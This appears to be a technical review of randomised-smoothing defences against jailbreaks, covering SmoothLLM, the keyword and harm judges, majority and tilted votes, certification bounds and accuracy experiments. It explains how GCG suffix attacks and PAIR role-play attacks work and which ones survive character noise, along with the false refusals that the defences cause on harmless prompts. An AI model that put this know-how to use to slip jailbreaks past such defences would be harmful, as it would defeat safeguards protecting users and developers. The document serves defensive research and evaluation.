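# Accuracy and robustness in randomised-smoothing defences for language models, and the tilted majority vote

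## How smoothing defences for language models work

Smoothing defences protect a large language model from prompts that try to make it misbehave. A program wrapped around the model makes several copies of each prompt, alters every copy at random, runs them all through the model and takes a vote on the responses. The technique comes from randomised smoothing, a method for making image classifiers resistant to tampering. The best-known version for language models is *SmoothLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023), published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2025. Its wrapper cannot detect attacks beforehand, so it alters harmless prompts too, and the model does worse on them. Much of the later work on these defences tries to recover the lost performance.

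### Suffix attacks and semantic attacks

Developers train chat models to refuse requests for harmful content. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets round the refusal. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, defines it as a direct prompting attack intended to circumvent restrictions on a model's outputs.

A suffix attack appends a string found by an optimisation program to an unchanged harmful request. The standard example is GCG (Greedy Coordinate Gradient), which by default makes about 256,000 queries to the model to find a single suffix. The suffix usually looks like gibberish, with word fragments and stray punctuation. Researchers measure how unusual it is with perplexity, a score that is high when a language model assigns a text low probability. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026), an audit of defences that work on the prompt, cites a measurement in which nearly 90% of GCG suffixes had a perplexity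 above 1000.

A semantic attack is written in fluent language. It may set up a role-play or wrap the request in a story that makes it seem legitimate. In PAIR, the usual example, a second language model writes such prompts and revises them based on the target's replies. Fluency is the main difference between the two families, and *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model* (2024) treats it as a key distinguishing factor among jailbreaks generally. In *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing*, Ji, Hou and colleagues similarly distinguish "token-based" from semantic attacks, and argue that early defences looked promising only against the former.

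A GCG suffix works only as an exact string. The SmoothLLM team report on the blog DebugML that randomly inserting or replacing 10% of a suffix's characters cut the attack's success by an order of magnitude. PAIR instead writes persuasive paragraphs, which remain persuasive with a few typing errors. SmoothLLM therefore pushed GCG's success rate below 1% but only halved PAIR's on two of the models tested, Vicuna and GPT-4.

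The attack success rate (ASR) is the percentage of attack prompts that get a response judged to be a jailbreak, so it depends on who or what does the judging.

### Randomised smoothing, from images to text

An attacker can often change an image so slightly that no person would notice and still make a classifier mislabel it. Lecuyer and colleagues proposed randomised smoothing as a provable defence against this, and Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved the tightest possible guarantee for it. Take any classifier f and an image x. Add random Gaussian noise ε to every pixel, with standard deviation σ, and ask f for a label; repeat many times. The smoothed classifier g returns the label that f gives most often:

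g(x) = the class c for which P(f(x + ε) = c) is largest.

Suppose the leading class has probability at least pA and every other class at most pB. Then no change to the image with a Euclidean size less than R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)) can alter g's answer, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. The noise that masks tampering also obscures some of the picture. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, the smoothed classifier got 67% of untampered images right at σ = 0.25 and 44% at σ = 1. Cohen and his co-authors describe σ as the control on a trade-off between robustness and accuracy, so the accuracy that language models lose under smoothing has a precedent in image classification.

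A language model writes open-ended text, whereas an image classifier picks from a fixed list of classes. Two correct answers to the same question rarely match word for word, so there is usually no most frequent answer for a smoothing defence to return.

Text also needs a different kind of noise, because a letter can't be changed slightly the way a pixel's brightness can. It either stays the same or becomes another letter. *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) treats this as the central obstacle to applying Gaussian smoothing to language. Smoothing with discrete noise existed before SmoothLLM, and Robey and his co-authors place their method in that line of work. But replacing a few characters can turn one question into another, while faint Gaussian noise seldom changes what a photograph shows.

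The most consequential difference from image smoothing is what the copies vote on. In image smoothing, they vote on the answer itself, so if noise causes f to err on a minority of copies, the majority outvotes them. SmoothLLM first labels each response as jailbroken or not, and the copies vote only on that label. The procedure never compares the content of different responses.

### SmoothLLM step by step

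The defence has three settings. N is the number of copies, q is the percentage of characters to change in each, and γ is the share of copies that must count as jailbroken for the vote to return "jailbroken".

First the wrapper makes N copies of the prompt and perturbs each one independently, in one of three styles:

- Insert: choose q% of the characters at random and add a random new character after each.
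- Swap: choose q% of the characters at random and replace each with a random one.
- Patch: choose one unbroken stretch, q% of the prompt long, and replace all of it with random characters.

The new characters come from a set of 100 that includes digits, upper- and lower-case letters, punctuation and other printable symbols. The wrapper perturbs all of the user's text, including the harmful request and any suffix, because a defender does not know whether there is a suffix or where it begins.

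Next the model answers every perturbed copy. A judge, written JB, labels each response 1 if it counts as a jailbreak and 0 if it does not. The vote V is 1 if the share of responses labelled 1 exceeds γ, and 0 otherwise. The ordinary majority vote uses γ = 1/2, so a tie gives V = 0. A later variant, the "tilted" vote, uses γ = (N−1)/N. Finally, the wrapper picks at random one of the responses whose label matches V and returns it to the user.

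For example, a harmful request might carry a GCG suffix. The random changes break the suffix in most copies, so the model receives a plain harmful request with some noise around it and refuses. Most labels are 0, so V is 0, and the user receives one of the refusals. The changes in a single copy might miss the suffix's weak points, so the method draws several copies. Image smoothing typically needs hundreds or thousands of samples per input, whereas Robey and colleagues generally used 20 copies or fewer. The model needs no retraining, and the wrapper only needs to be able to send it prompts. NIST lists the extra queries and a possible loss of output quality as drawbacks.

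### The keyword judge and the harm judge

Two quite different functions go by the name JB, and they disagree about the most common kind of response there is.

The keyword judge returns 0 if it finds a phrase typical of refusals, and 1 otherwise. The code that Robey (2023) released for *SmoothLLM* searches the whole response for any of thirteen phrases, including "I'm sorry", "I cannot", "As an AI" and "Hello!". This method can misclassify both refusals and helpful replies. For example, a helpful reply that contains "As an example" gets a 0 because "As an" is on the list. For commercial models, the paper used a longer list that included ordinary words such as "legally" and "creativity". The short list has nonetheless become a convention. PandaGuard, an independent toolkit, includes the same thirteen phrases in its *Source code for panda_guard.role.defenses.smoothllm*.

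A harm judge, usually a language model itself, labels a response 1 only if the content is harmful. Robey and colleagues used Llama Guard, a model trained to classify unsafe text, for PAIR attacks and GPT-4 for two other attacks. Such judges make mistakes. Robey's doctoral thesis, *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2024), reports a test that compared six judges on 100 prompts and responses, using the majority opinion of three expert annotators as the standard.

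On refusals and on real jailbreaks the two kinds normally agree. Elsewhere they part:

| Response | Keyword judge | Harm judge |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal containing a listed phrase | 0 | 0 |
| Harmful instructions | 1 | 1 |
| Helpful answer to a harmless question | 1 | 0 |
| Complaint that the prompt is unintelligible | 1, unless it contains a listed phrase | 0 |

The third row matters most. A normal, useful answer contains no refusal phrase, so the keyword judge labels it "jailbroken". For a harmless prompt, V = 1 under that judge means only that the model answered. A harm judge gives V = 0 for the same prompt, which is also the label for a blocked attack. Any rule that handles V = 0 specially will therefore treat harmless prompts in opposite ways depending on which judge it uses.

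The problem in the last row has also distorted measurements of attacks. With q at 20%, Llama2 sometimes replied that its input was a series of unrelated words and symbols. The keyword judge counted these replies as jailbreaks, and for small N the measured ASR rose as the noise increased. Robey and colleagues call this passing the "incoherency threshold" and advise keeping q small enough that the prompt retains its meaning.

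The released code uses the same phrase list to label the copies inside the vote and to score the final response when it computes the ASR. An experimenter can use a different judge for each task.

### A harmless prompt with five copies

Take an invented example: a user asks the model to "Convert 350 degrees Fahrenheit to Celsius." The correct answer is about 177 °C. The prompt has 42 characters, so swap noise with q = 10% selects four of them in each copy (the code rounds down). With N = 5 the wrapper might produce this:

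| Perturbed copy | Response | Keyword judge | Harm judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| `Conv#rt 350 degr7es Fahrenhekt to CelsiuM.` | About 177 °C | 1 | 0 |
| `Convert 850 deg!ees Fahr=nheit to Ce1sius.` | About 454 °C | 1 | 0 |
| `Co%vert 350 degrees Fah?enheit Qo Cels8us.` | About 177 °C | 1 | 0 |
| `Convert 3z0 dYgrees Fahrenh^it tR Celsius.` | "I'm sorry", and a request to restate the number | 0 | 0 |
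| `Convert 350 degrees gahrenheiP to+Cel4ius.` | About 177 °C | 1 | 0 |

With the keyword judge, four of the five labels are 1. This share, 0.8, is more than half, so V = 1 and the wrapper chooses at random among the four responses that contain a number. The user has a one in four chance of being told the wrong temperature, 454 °C. With a harm judge, all five labels are 0, so V = 0 and the wrapper chooses among all five responses. The user then has a one in five chance of getting the wrong temperature and a one in five chance of getting an apology.

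This example involves no attack, and the vote works as designed. The problem arises in the last step, when the wrapper returns a single response. The model never saw the question as the user typed it, so that response answers a damaged version. A vote on the answers themselves, as in image smoothing, would have returned 177 °C, which the model gave for three of the five copies. Raising N makes the label more reliable and, with the keyword judge, helps to screen out stray apologies, but the user still gets one response to one damaged prompt.

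The harm depends on where the noise lands. Most of the misspellings in the table are easy to read past, but a changed digit is not, and four random positions out of 42 have about a 27% chance of including at least one of the three digits. Patch noise would leave most of the sentence clean, but a four-character patch could wipe out the whole number.

### Nominal accuracy and how to measure it

Nominal accuracy, also called nominal or clean performance, is how well a model does on ordinary, unattacked prompts. A defence needs to be tested on this too, because a low attack success rate (ASR) is easy to get. Robey and colleagues point out that a system that never replies, or that replaces every character of every prompt, would resist any jailbreak but be useless.

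They also note that choosing test data is harder for language models than for image recognition. An attacker may tamper with any picture, so one set of pictures can test both robustness and accuracy. Jailbreaks only concern requests for harmful content, and the standard collection of such requests contains no harmless prompts. Experimenters therefore have to test accuracy with other material, of which there are four main kinds.

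Question-answering benchmarks count correct choices from a short list. The SmoothLLM paper used PIQA, which tests everyday physical reasoning; OpenBookQA, which tests elementary science; and ToxiGen, which tests recognition of hateful statements. These benchmarks are easy to score, but not all of them can show a clear loss of accuracy. Undefended Llama2 got 76.7% on PIQA but only 51.6% on ToxiGen, where random guessing between the two labels would get about half, so a defence could hardly lower the ToxiGen score further.

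In instruction-following tests, the model must write text that meets conditions a program can check, such as a length limit or a required word. The tests measure both the share of individual instructions the model follows and the share of prompts where it follows all of them. Because the model has to produce text, and garbling one condition can spoil the result, these tests come closer to measuring what a chatbot user would notice.

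Win rates come from pairwise comparisons, in which a person or another language model sees two responses to the same request, for instance from the defended and the undefended model, and picks the better one. This method can capture differences in quality that a fixed answer key can't, but the result depends on the judge's taste.

The fourth measure counts false refusals, which are refusals of harmless requests. The other measures can obscure these, because a quiz marks both a refusal and a wrong answer as incorrect. A smoothing defence can cause a false refusal when the model refuses a garbled copy of the request, or when the vote comes out as 0 and the user receives a refusal that most copies did not vote for.

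In the introduction to their earlier paper, Robey, Wong and colleagues wrote that robustness is "not at odds with nominal performance", but in the abstract of the journal version, *SmoothLLM* (2025), they acknowledge a "small, though non-negligible trade-off" between the two.

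## Theory: what the noise costs and what the vote threshold can change

The trade-off that Robey and colleagues acknowledge comes from the noise. Only one of SmoothLLM's settings, the percentage q, controls how much noise there is, and so how damaged each copy is when the model reads it. The margin γ affects only how the labels combine into V after the model has written all its responses. Raising either setting usually makes the defence stricter, but the drawbacks are different.

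### Why no margin can repair a damaged answer

The damage to a prompt grows with q. In the earlier question about converting 350 degrees, swap noise leaves all three digits unchanged in 86% of copies at q = 5%, but in only 73% at q = 10%.

Changing γ can't raise those percentages. To see what it can do, let c₁ be the chance that a response labelled 1 answers a harmless prompt correctly, and c₀ the same chance for a response labelled 0. SmoothLLM returns a random response whose label matches V, so

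P(correct) = P(V = 1) × c₁ + P(V = 0) × c₀.

The margin affects only the two weights, P(V = 1) and P(V = 0). They sum to 1, so accuracy can't exceed the larger of c₁ and c₀, which are both measured on responses to damaged prompts. With the keyword judge, c₀ is close to zero because most responses labelled 0 are refusals. A low margin can at most stop the vote from choosing a refusal when the model answered some of the copies. With a harm judge, nearly every response to a harmless prompt is labelled 0, so V is 0 at any margin and accuracy is the same as for a response to a single damaged copy.

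In the temperature example, the keyword judge gave four of the five copies a 1, and three of those four responses were right. With any margin below 0.8, V = 1 and the user has a 75% chance of getting the right answer. The tilted margin for five copies is 0.8. The share of 1s is also 0.8, so it does not exceed the margin, V = 0, and the user always gets the apology, the only response labelled 0. To return an undamaged answer, the wrapper has to do something other than choose among the responses to the copies, such as giving the model the original prompt after the vote.

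### The vote as a binomial sum

For a given prompt, α is the chance that one perturbed copy gets the label 0, and p = 1 − α is the chance that it gets the label 1. Both depend on the model, the noise and the judge. The choice of judge alone can make a large difference. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) tested attacks written in low-resource languages on three open-weight models. The mean success rate was 96.0% when the judge was keyword matching and 2.7% when it was a language model that scored harmfulness.

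The wrapper perturbs each copy independently, so the number of 0 labels behaves like the number of heads in N tosses of a biased coin. V is 0 when the number of 1 labels is at most γN, which means that at least N − ⌊γN⌋ labels are 0 (the brackets mean "round down"). Adding up the probabilities of those outcomes gives

P(V = 0) = Σ C(N, t) αᵗ (1 − α)ᴺ⁻ᵗ, for t from N − ⌊γN⌋ to N,

where C(N, t) is the number of ways to choose t copies out of N.

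For the ordinary majority vote, the sum starts at N/2, rounded up. Robey and colleagues use this version in their robustness guarantee. They call the result the defence success probability, which is the chance that the user gets a response that is not a jailbreak. That chance equals P(V = 0) only because the wrapper returns a response whose label matches the vote.

For the tilted vote, the sum starts at t = 1. The only outcome it leaves out is the one in which every copy gets a 1, so

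P(V = 0) = 1 − (1 − α)ᴺ.

With ten copies, the chance that V = 1 is as follows:

| p, the chance that one copy gets a 1 | Majority vote | Tilted vote |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 4.7% | 0.0006% |
| 0.5 | 38% | 0.1% |
| 0.8 | 97% | 11% |
| 0.95 | over 99.9% | 60% |

For an attack prompt, V = 1 means that the jailbreak gets through. A majority vote amplifies the more likely outcome. With ten copies, it nearly always stops an attack that survives the noise 30% of the time, but an attack that survives 80% of the time gets through 97% of the time, and more copies would raise that figure. Under the tilted vote, the attack has to survive in every copy, so more copies always help the defence. This matters most for semantic attacks, which often keep their meaning under character noise. Even so, an attack that survives 95% of the time gets through a tilted vote of ten copies more than half the time.

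### What a strict vote costs on harmless prompts

Raising γ can change V only from 1 to 0, for harmless prompts as well as attacks. Under the keyword judge, a harmless prompt needs V = 1 to get an answer. With ten perturbed copies, the tilted vote is 0 if the model refuses any of them. This happens in 9.6% of cases if the model refuses each copy 1% of the time, and in 40% of cases if it refuses each copy 5% of the time.

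The majority vote is 0 only when five or more of the ten copies draw refusals. This happens about once in 40 million prompts at a 1% refusal rate, and about once in 16,000 at 5%. Adding copies makes these accidental zeros rarer under the majority vote but more common under the tilted vote. Going from 10 to 20 copies raises the tilted vote's rate of accidental zeros from 9.6% to 18% at a 1% refusal rate, and from 40% to 64% at 5%.

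An intermediate margin can be a better compromise. With γ = 0.7 and ten copies, V is 1 when at least eight labels are 1. An attack with p = 0.3 then gets through 0.16% of the time, and a harmless prompt with a 5% refusal rate per copy (p = 0.95) gets V = 0 1.2% of the time. This works because the two values of p are far apart. The same margin would protect much less against an attack with p = 0.8.

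A harm judge removes this drawback because it labels ordinary answers 0, so V would be 0 under the majority vote too. Any harmless answer it mislabels as harmful becomes less likely to affect the vote as γ rises.

### The k-unstable assumption

Turning the binomial sum into a guarantee requires a value for α. Robey and colleagues get theirs by assuming that the suffix is k-unstable, meaning that the jailbreak fails if at least k of the suffix's characters have changed and succeeds if fewer have.

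The value of α then follows from counting. Say the prompt has m characters, m_S of them in the suffix. Swap noise selects M = ⌊qm⌋ positions at random, and the chance that exactly i of them fall in the suffix is

P(X = i) = C(m_S, i) × C(m − m_S, M − i) / C(m, M).

This is the hypergeometric distribution, which describes drawing without replacement. Each new character comes from a set of 100, so it matches the old one 1% of the time. α is the total probability that at least k suffix characters change, allowing for these matches. The published formula has C(M, i) where it should have C(m_S, i). This must be a misprint, because the formula as printed would put α near zero at the usual prompt lengths.

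The Llama2 attack prompts in the SmoothLLM experiments averaged 168 characters, with 95 in the suffix. For those lengths and ten copies, the corrected formula gives:

| k | q | α | V = 0, majority vote | V = 0, tilted vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5% | 0.50 | 62% | 99.9% |
| 5 | 10% | 0.99 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 8 | 5% | 0.008 | under 0.1% | 8% |
| 8 | 10% | 0.78 | 99% | over 99.9% |

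Doubling the noise from q = 5% to q = 10% takes a suffix with k = 8 from almost certain success against the majority vote to almost certain failure. No choice of margin could make up for that difference, because at q = 5% the noise rarely breaks the suffix. With k = 5, however, the tilted vote at q = 5% protects about as well as the majority vote at q = 10%. A stricter margin can't improve an answer to a damaged prompt, but it may allow the defender to damage the prompts less. Under the keyword judge, the stricter margin would cause more false refusals.

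There are good reasons to doubt the assumption. It says that the suffix fails once an exact number of its characters have changed, no matter which ones. Robey and colleagues define it for a suffix attached to an intact request, but their noise also changes the request, and their proof ignores any effect of those changes. A semantic attack such as PAIR may have no suffix in which to count changes.

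### A relaxed assumption and the measured decay

Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, tested how suddenly attacks fail. They took 500 malicious prompts, built GCG and PAIR attacks from them, and measured success on the 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama2 and Vicuna as they changed more and more characters. Success fell quickly at first and then levelled off above zero. A curve of the form

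ASR(i) = a e⁻ᵇⁱ + c

fitted the results well, where i is the number of changed characters, b the speed of the decay and c the level at which it stops.

For GCG on Llama2, swap noise gave a = 0.292, b = 0.376 and c = 0.013. Patch noise gave a = 0.165, b = 0.112 and c = 0.043. After ten changes, the fitted success rate is about 2% for swap noise and nearly 10% for patch noise. Kumarappan and Mehrotra suggest that an attack depends on a few critical characters. They suggest scattered changes are likely to hit these early, while a single block can miss them. PAIR's success rate generally fell more slowly and levelled off higher, which they attribute to its reliance on meaning.

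They therefore replace the sharp threshold with a probability. A suffix is (k, ε)-unstable if, once the noise has changed at least k of its characters, the jailbreak succeeds with probability at most ε. This gives

α ≥ (1 − ε) × P(X ≥ k).

The definition covers the noise's effects on the rest of the prompt, including damage to the request. Setting ε to zero again requires the attack to always fail after k changes. The fitted curves show why this is unrealistic. If attack success levels off at c, no value of k, however large, can justify an ε below c.

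In Kumarappan and Mehrotra's worked example, an organisation wants to block GCG attacks on Llama2 at least 95% of the time and accepts ε = 0.05. The swap curve drops below 5% at k = 6. For a 240-character prompt with a 100-character suffix and q = 10%, they describe N = 10 as typically sufficient, which is far more than the example needs. The bound gives α of at least 0.93, and at that level two copies meet the target because a tie counts as V = 0. The result depends almost entirely on whether ε is right. Kumarappan and Mehrotra say that defenders would need to refit the curve for each model and attack, and their guarantee assumes an attacker who does not adapt to the defence.

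### Bounds that do not depend on k

Another approach is to leave α unexplained and ask how large it has to be. Lin, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing*, use Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far the average of independent trials is likely to stray from its expected value. If δ is the failure rate that the defender will tolerate, a majority vote meets the target whenever

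α ≥ 1/2 + √(ln(1/δ) / 2N).

For ten copies and a 5% failure rate, the bound on α comes to 0.887. This is a sufficient condition, not a necessary one, although Lin and colleagues call the bound tight and present it as a requirement. Under the exact binomial sum, an α of about 0.70 is enough. With 20 copies, the bound gives 0.77 and the exact sum gives 0.65. The tilted vote with ten copies needs an α of 0.26.

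Lin and colleagues then assume that α rises at least linearly with the noise q, α(q) ≥ α(0) + Lq, and derive a minimum value for q. They call L a Lipschitz constant, but a Lipschitz condition limits how fast a function can change, and they need a minimum rate of increase. L therefore has to be measured for each attack, much like k and ε. The result also lacks the upper limit on noise that harmless prompts would require.

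In *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) use a detector, a language model instructed to score prompts for harmfulness, and average its scores over many noisy copies of a prompt. They then calculate how low an attacker could push that average by substituting any d tokens (the word fragments that a model reads). The calculation does not assume that attacks are fragile, and it holds whatever the detector's inner workings.

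Their formula for masking noise shows how demanding this is. Suppose that the noise hides each token with probability β, and that the average score for the original harmful prompt is s. After the attack, the average is at least

s − (1 − βᵈ).

An original copy and an attacked copy are sure to look the same only if the noise hides all d altered tokens, which happens with probability βᵈ. With β = 0.1 and two altered tokens, this happens for 1% of copies. Even if the score s is 0.995 before the attack, the guaranteed score after it is only 0.005.

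To certify anything, Chen and colleagues therefore had to count a prompt as harmful when its average score reached 0.0046%. In a check on six combinations of model and noise, raising that threshold to 10% or 50% reduced the average number of token changes covered by the certificate to zero. For comparison, a tilted vote over ten copies gives V = 0 when at least one copy gets a 0, while a majority vote does so when at least five do.

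At the tiny threshold, with SmoothLLM-style character noise, the guarantee for a GPT-4o detector covered an average of 3.84 changed characters. In a separate test that imitated a suffix attack on a Llama-3 detector, it reached 5.26. A GCG suffix has around 95 characters, so these guarantees are sound but cover far fewer changes than an attacker makes. Chen and colleagues chose the threshold by checking harmless prompts, and they say this is not an independent estimate of how often the detector would flag harmless prompts in general.

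Their analysis also shows that noise can make harm harder to recognise. If a request's harmful meaning depends on K tokens, the noise removes all of them in a fraction βᴷ of copies, and the average score can't exceed 1 − βᴷ. As β approaches 1, the noisy copies of harmless and harmful prompts become more alike. More noise is therefore not always safer, even if the defender doesn't care about accuracy.

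### Noise and accuracy in image classifiers

The results for images are firmer, because the guarantee that Cohen and colleagues proved needs no assumption about the classifier or about how attacks fail. Their smoothed ImageNet classifiers lost accuracy at higher σ but gained protection against larger changes. At σ = 1, the classifier was correct on 12% of images and provably stayed correct under any change of size up to 3. At σ = 0.25, this held for 49% of images, but only for changes of size up to 0.5.

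Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) proved in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* that better training can't remove the trade-off for some data. Their example is a task with two classes, one fairly reliable feature that matches the correct class 95% of the time, and many weak features that each carry little information about the class. Averaging the weak features identifies the class more than 99% of the time. But an attacker who can shift every feature slightly can make all the weak ones point to the wrong class, while hardly affecting the reliable one.

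If the reliable feature is right with probability r, then by their theorem a classifier's accuracy under attack is at most r/(1 − r) times its error rate on untampered data. With r = 0.95 the multiplier is 19, so a classifier that is 99% accurate on untampered data is at most 19% accurate under attack. A classifier that uses only the reliable feature is 95% accurate in both conditions. More training data would not remove the conflict between accuracy and robustness, because it comes from the task itself.

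This result applies only partly to jailbreaks. The classifier that Tsipras and colleagues studied has to be accurate and robust on the same inputs, whereas jailbreakers attack only with harmful requests. The theorem doesn't rule out a defence that uses noise to decide whether a prompt is safe and leaves the answers to safe prompts unchanged. The difficulty is then telling safe prompts from harmful ones, and a version of the image problem could return there if an attacker can imitate the most useful signs of a harmless request.

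Developers commonly train image classifiers on noisy pictures so that they cope better with the noise used in smoothing. SmoothLLM lacks this advantage because it doesn't retrain the language model to handle the noise it adds to prompts.

### Variation between prompts

The binomial sum is correct for a single prompt with a known α, as long as the wrapper draws its noise independently. It can be badly wrong with an average α for a collection of prompts, because copies of the same prompt tend to succeed or fail together. If 30% of attack prompts survive the noise every time and the rest never do, the true success rate is 30% under both votes, but the table's figures for the average p of 0.3 are 4.7% under the majority vote and 0.0006% under the tilted vote.

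Real collections are probably less extreme. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) models the unknown success probability of repeated attack attempts with a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1. A Beta distribution with parameters 0.3 and 0.7 also has an average of 0.3, but puts most prompts near 0 or 1. Ten copies would then let through 25% of attacks under the majority vote and 6.6% under the tilted vote. The tilted vote is still safer, but its failure rate is about 11,000 times what the simple calculation gives.

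The direct evidence that requests differ is weak. When Nguyen and colleagues sampled 100 responses to each unaltered request, their harm judge found at least one success for half of the requests. This could mean that some requests are much easier to exploit than others, but a uniform success rate of about 0.7% per response would produce the same total.

The problem also affects the (k, ε) guarantee. Kumarappan and Mehrotra define ε for one suffix but estimate it from success rates across many prompts. If the average is 5%, every suffix might survive 5% of the time, in which case extra copies would help a great deal. Or one suffix in twenty might always survive, in which case no number of copies would stop it.

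On harmless prompts, the same variation makes the tilted vote look better. Suppose the model refuses every copy of one prompt in twenty and no copies of the others. It refuses 5% of copies on average, but the tilted vote then refuses 5% of prompts, not 40%. The majority vote also refuses 5%, far more than one in 16,000. So the gap between the two votes, in both safety and false refusals, is likely to be smaller than in the binomial table. How much smaller depends on the spread of α across prompts, which can't be determined from an average success rate.

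### The missing guarantee for nominal accuracy

Theory that covers accuracy and robustness together exists for ordinary classifiers. *Reconcile Certified Robustness and Accuracy for DNN-based Smoothed Majority Vote Classifier* (Jin, Yi and Huang, 2025) derives an upper limit on the error rate that holds for new data, even under any tampering within a certain radius. The proof covers feedforward networks that choose between fixed classes, where a correct answer is easy to define.

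The guarantees for language models concern the chance that a harmful prompt gets the label 0, or that a detector still recognises it. None of them limits how often a harmless prompt gets a wrong answer or a refusal.

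## Experiments on how much accuracy character noise costs

No theorem limits how much smoothing reduces accuracy on harmless prompts, so the evidence has to come from experiments. Robey and colleagues ran the first experiments on two open-weight chat models, Llama2 with 7 billion parameters and Vicuna with 13 billion. They tested each model on three multiple-choice benchmarks with the ordinary majority vote, setting q to 2% or 5% and using between 2 and 20 copies. A later revision of the paper added a test of instruction following. Both models date from 2023, so the scores are now mostly of historical interest, though the kinds of damage behind them are less dated.

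### Scores compared with guessing

PIQA, the test of everyday physical reasoning, gives the clearest result. With q = 5% and 20 copies, the scores were as follows:

| Model | No defence | Patch noise | Swap noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2 | 76.7% | 70.3% | 64.3% |
| Vicuna | 77.4% | 71.9% | 66.1% |

These drops look milder than they are because each PIQA question has two options, so random guessing scores 50%. Suppose that a model can solve a share k of the questions and picks at random on the rest. Its score is then k + (1 − k)/2. Under this assumption, undefended Llama2 can solve 53% of the questions without noise, 41% under patch noise and 29% under swap noise, which is a loss of nearly half under swap noise. For Vicuna, the three figures are 55%, 44% and 32%.

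OpenBookQA, the elementary science test, has four options per question, so guessing scores 25% on average. Without a defence, Llama2 scored 33.8% and Vicuna 33.1%, less than nine points better than guessing. At q = 2%, Llama2 kept most of that margin, scoring from 30.8% to 32.6% with two and six copies. At q = 5%, both models scored between 23% and 29%. Guessing every answer on the standard 500-question test set would give a score between about 21% and 29% in 95% of attempts, so the results at q = 5% are no evidence that either model could still do the task.

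Robey and colleagues nonetheless call the defended and undefended scores on OpenBookQA and ToxiGen "particularly close". On OpenBookQA they are close only because the undefended score was already weak and had little room to fall.

Accuracy had even less room to fall on ToxiGen, because the undefended models scored little better than the 50% expected from guessing, with Llama2 at 51.6% and Vicuna at 52.9%. With q = 2% and two or six copies, Llama2 scored between 49.3% and 49.8%. PIQA is therefore the only one of the three datasets that is much use for estimating the size of the loss.

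### What the copies voted on

Scores tended to rise with the number of copies. At q = 2%, going from two copies to six raised Llama2's PIQA score from 63.0% to 64.5% under swap noise and from 66.2% to 69.7% under patch noise. Robey and colleagues attribute this to a better estimate of the majority vote. But SmoothLLM's copies vote only on the jailbreak label, so extra copies don't improve the one response the user gets.

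Refusals could explain the first step. With two copies and a keyword judge, one refusal makes V = 0, and the user gets the refusal. If the model refused 2.5% of copies, users would get refusals on about 5% of questions with two copies and almost none with six, so adding more copies would not help further. Yet under patch noise Llama2 scored 70.3% with q = 5% and 20 copies, slightly better than its 69.7% with q = 2% and six copies, even though the noise had more than doubled.

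That is hard to explain if the wrapper returns one random response. In the benchmark runs, the copies probably voted on the answers themselves, as they do in image smoothing. That would explain the result, since a majority of 20 can outvote a few copies that the noise has spoiled. The code that Robey and colleagues released doesn't show whether the runs used such a vote, because it contains no benchmark script and its only vote is on the jailbreak label.

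If the copies did vote on answers, the 20-copy scores overstate SmoothLLM's accuracy. A two-copy vote is no more accurate on average than a single copy, because two copies that disagree produce a tie. The two-copy scores would then be the better estimate of what a user would get from SmoothLLM. Under swap noise at q = 2%, Llama2 lost 13.7 points with two copies, more than the 12.4 points it lost at q = 5% with 20 copies.

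### Broken words

Some of the accuracy loss occurs even when a person could still read the prompt easily. A tokeniser cuts the text into tokens before the model reads it, and a common word is often a single token. When one letter changes, the tokeniser splits the word into fragments that the model has rarely seen together.

Zhuo, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *On the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbations*, isolated this effect by giving models clean problems from GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems, with every character as a separate token. Llama3.1-8B's accuracy fell from 82.8% to 69.6%, although the text was the same. The 70-billion-parameter version fell only from 93.6% to 88.3%, and Qwen3-32B from 95.6% to 93.0%. The models in SmoothLLM's tests were nearer the small end of this size range.

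Accuracy also depends on the type of noise. When Zhuo and colleagues inserted the letter A after every character, Qwen3-30B solved 3.2% of the problems, fewer than when they inserted two. The tokeniser had merged many of the single As with neighbouring letters into misleading tokens. Once the researchers forced it to keep the characters separate, one A no longer lowered accuracy more than two. SmoothLLM's noise consists of ordinary printable characters, which can merge in the same way. Varied noise is also harder to ignore. Qwen3-30B solved 67.1% of the problems when one invisible character was repeated throughout, but 2.2% when the researchers drew from 256 different ones.

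These tests add at least one noise character after every real one, which is far harsher than SmoothLLM at q = 5%, so their scores can't be applied to it. But they suggest that part of the accuracy loss is avoidable. With one invisible character after each real one and reasoning mode off, Qwen3-30B scored 43.4%. An instruction to remove the noise first raised that to 66.0%, and a worked example raised it to 78.8%. SmoothLLM's wrapper passes the damaged copy to the model without a warning about the noise.

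*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of milder changes that leave a question's meaning intact. The changes were typos, split and merged words, extra spaces and deletions of small words, applied to six multiple-choice benchmarks. An automated judge checked 2,400 of the altered questions and found only five that had lost something essential. On average, the most damaging change on each benchmark still lowered accuracy by 6.5 points for Claude Opus 4.5, 9.3 for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning and 9.4 for Llama3.1-8B.

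### Damaged facts

Unlike those milder changes, SmoothLLM's noise can destroy a fact that the answer depends on, such as the 350 degrees in the earlier example.

The most misleading case is a digit that becomes a different digit, because nothing looks wrong, but this is fairly rare. Of the 100 possible replacements for a digit, nine are different digits, one is the same digit, and the other 90 leave a visibly broken number such as `3z0`. A careful model could output a clarifying question when the number is broken, but a multiple-choice test gives no credit for that, and a less careful model will guess.

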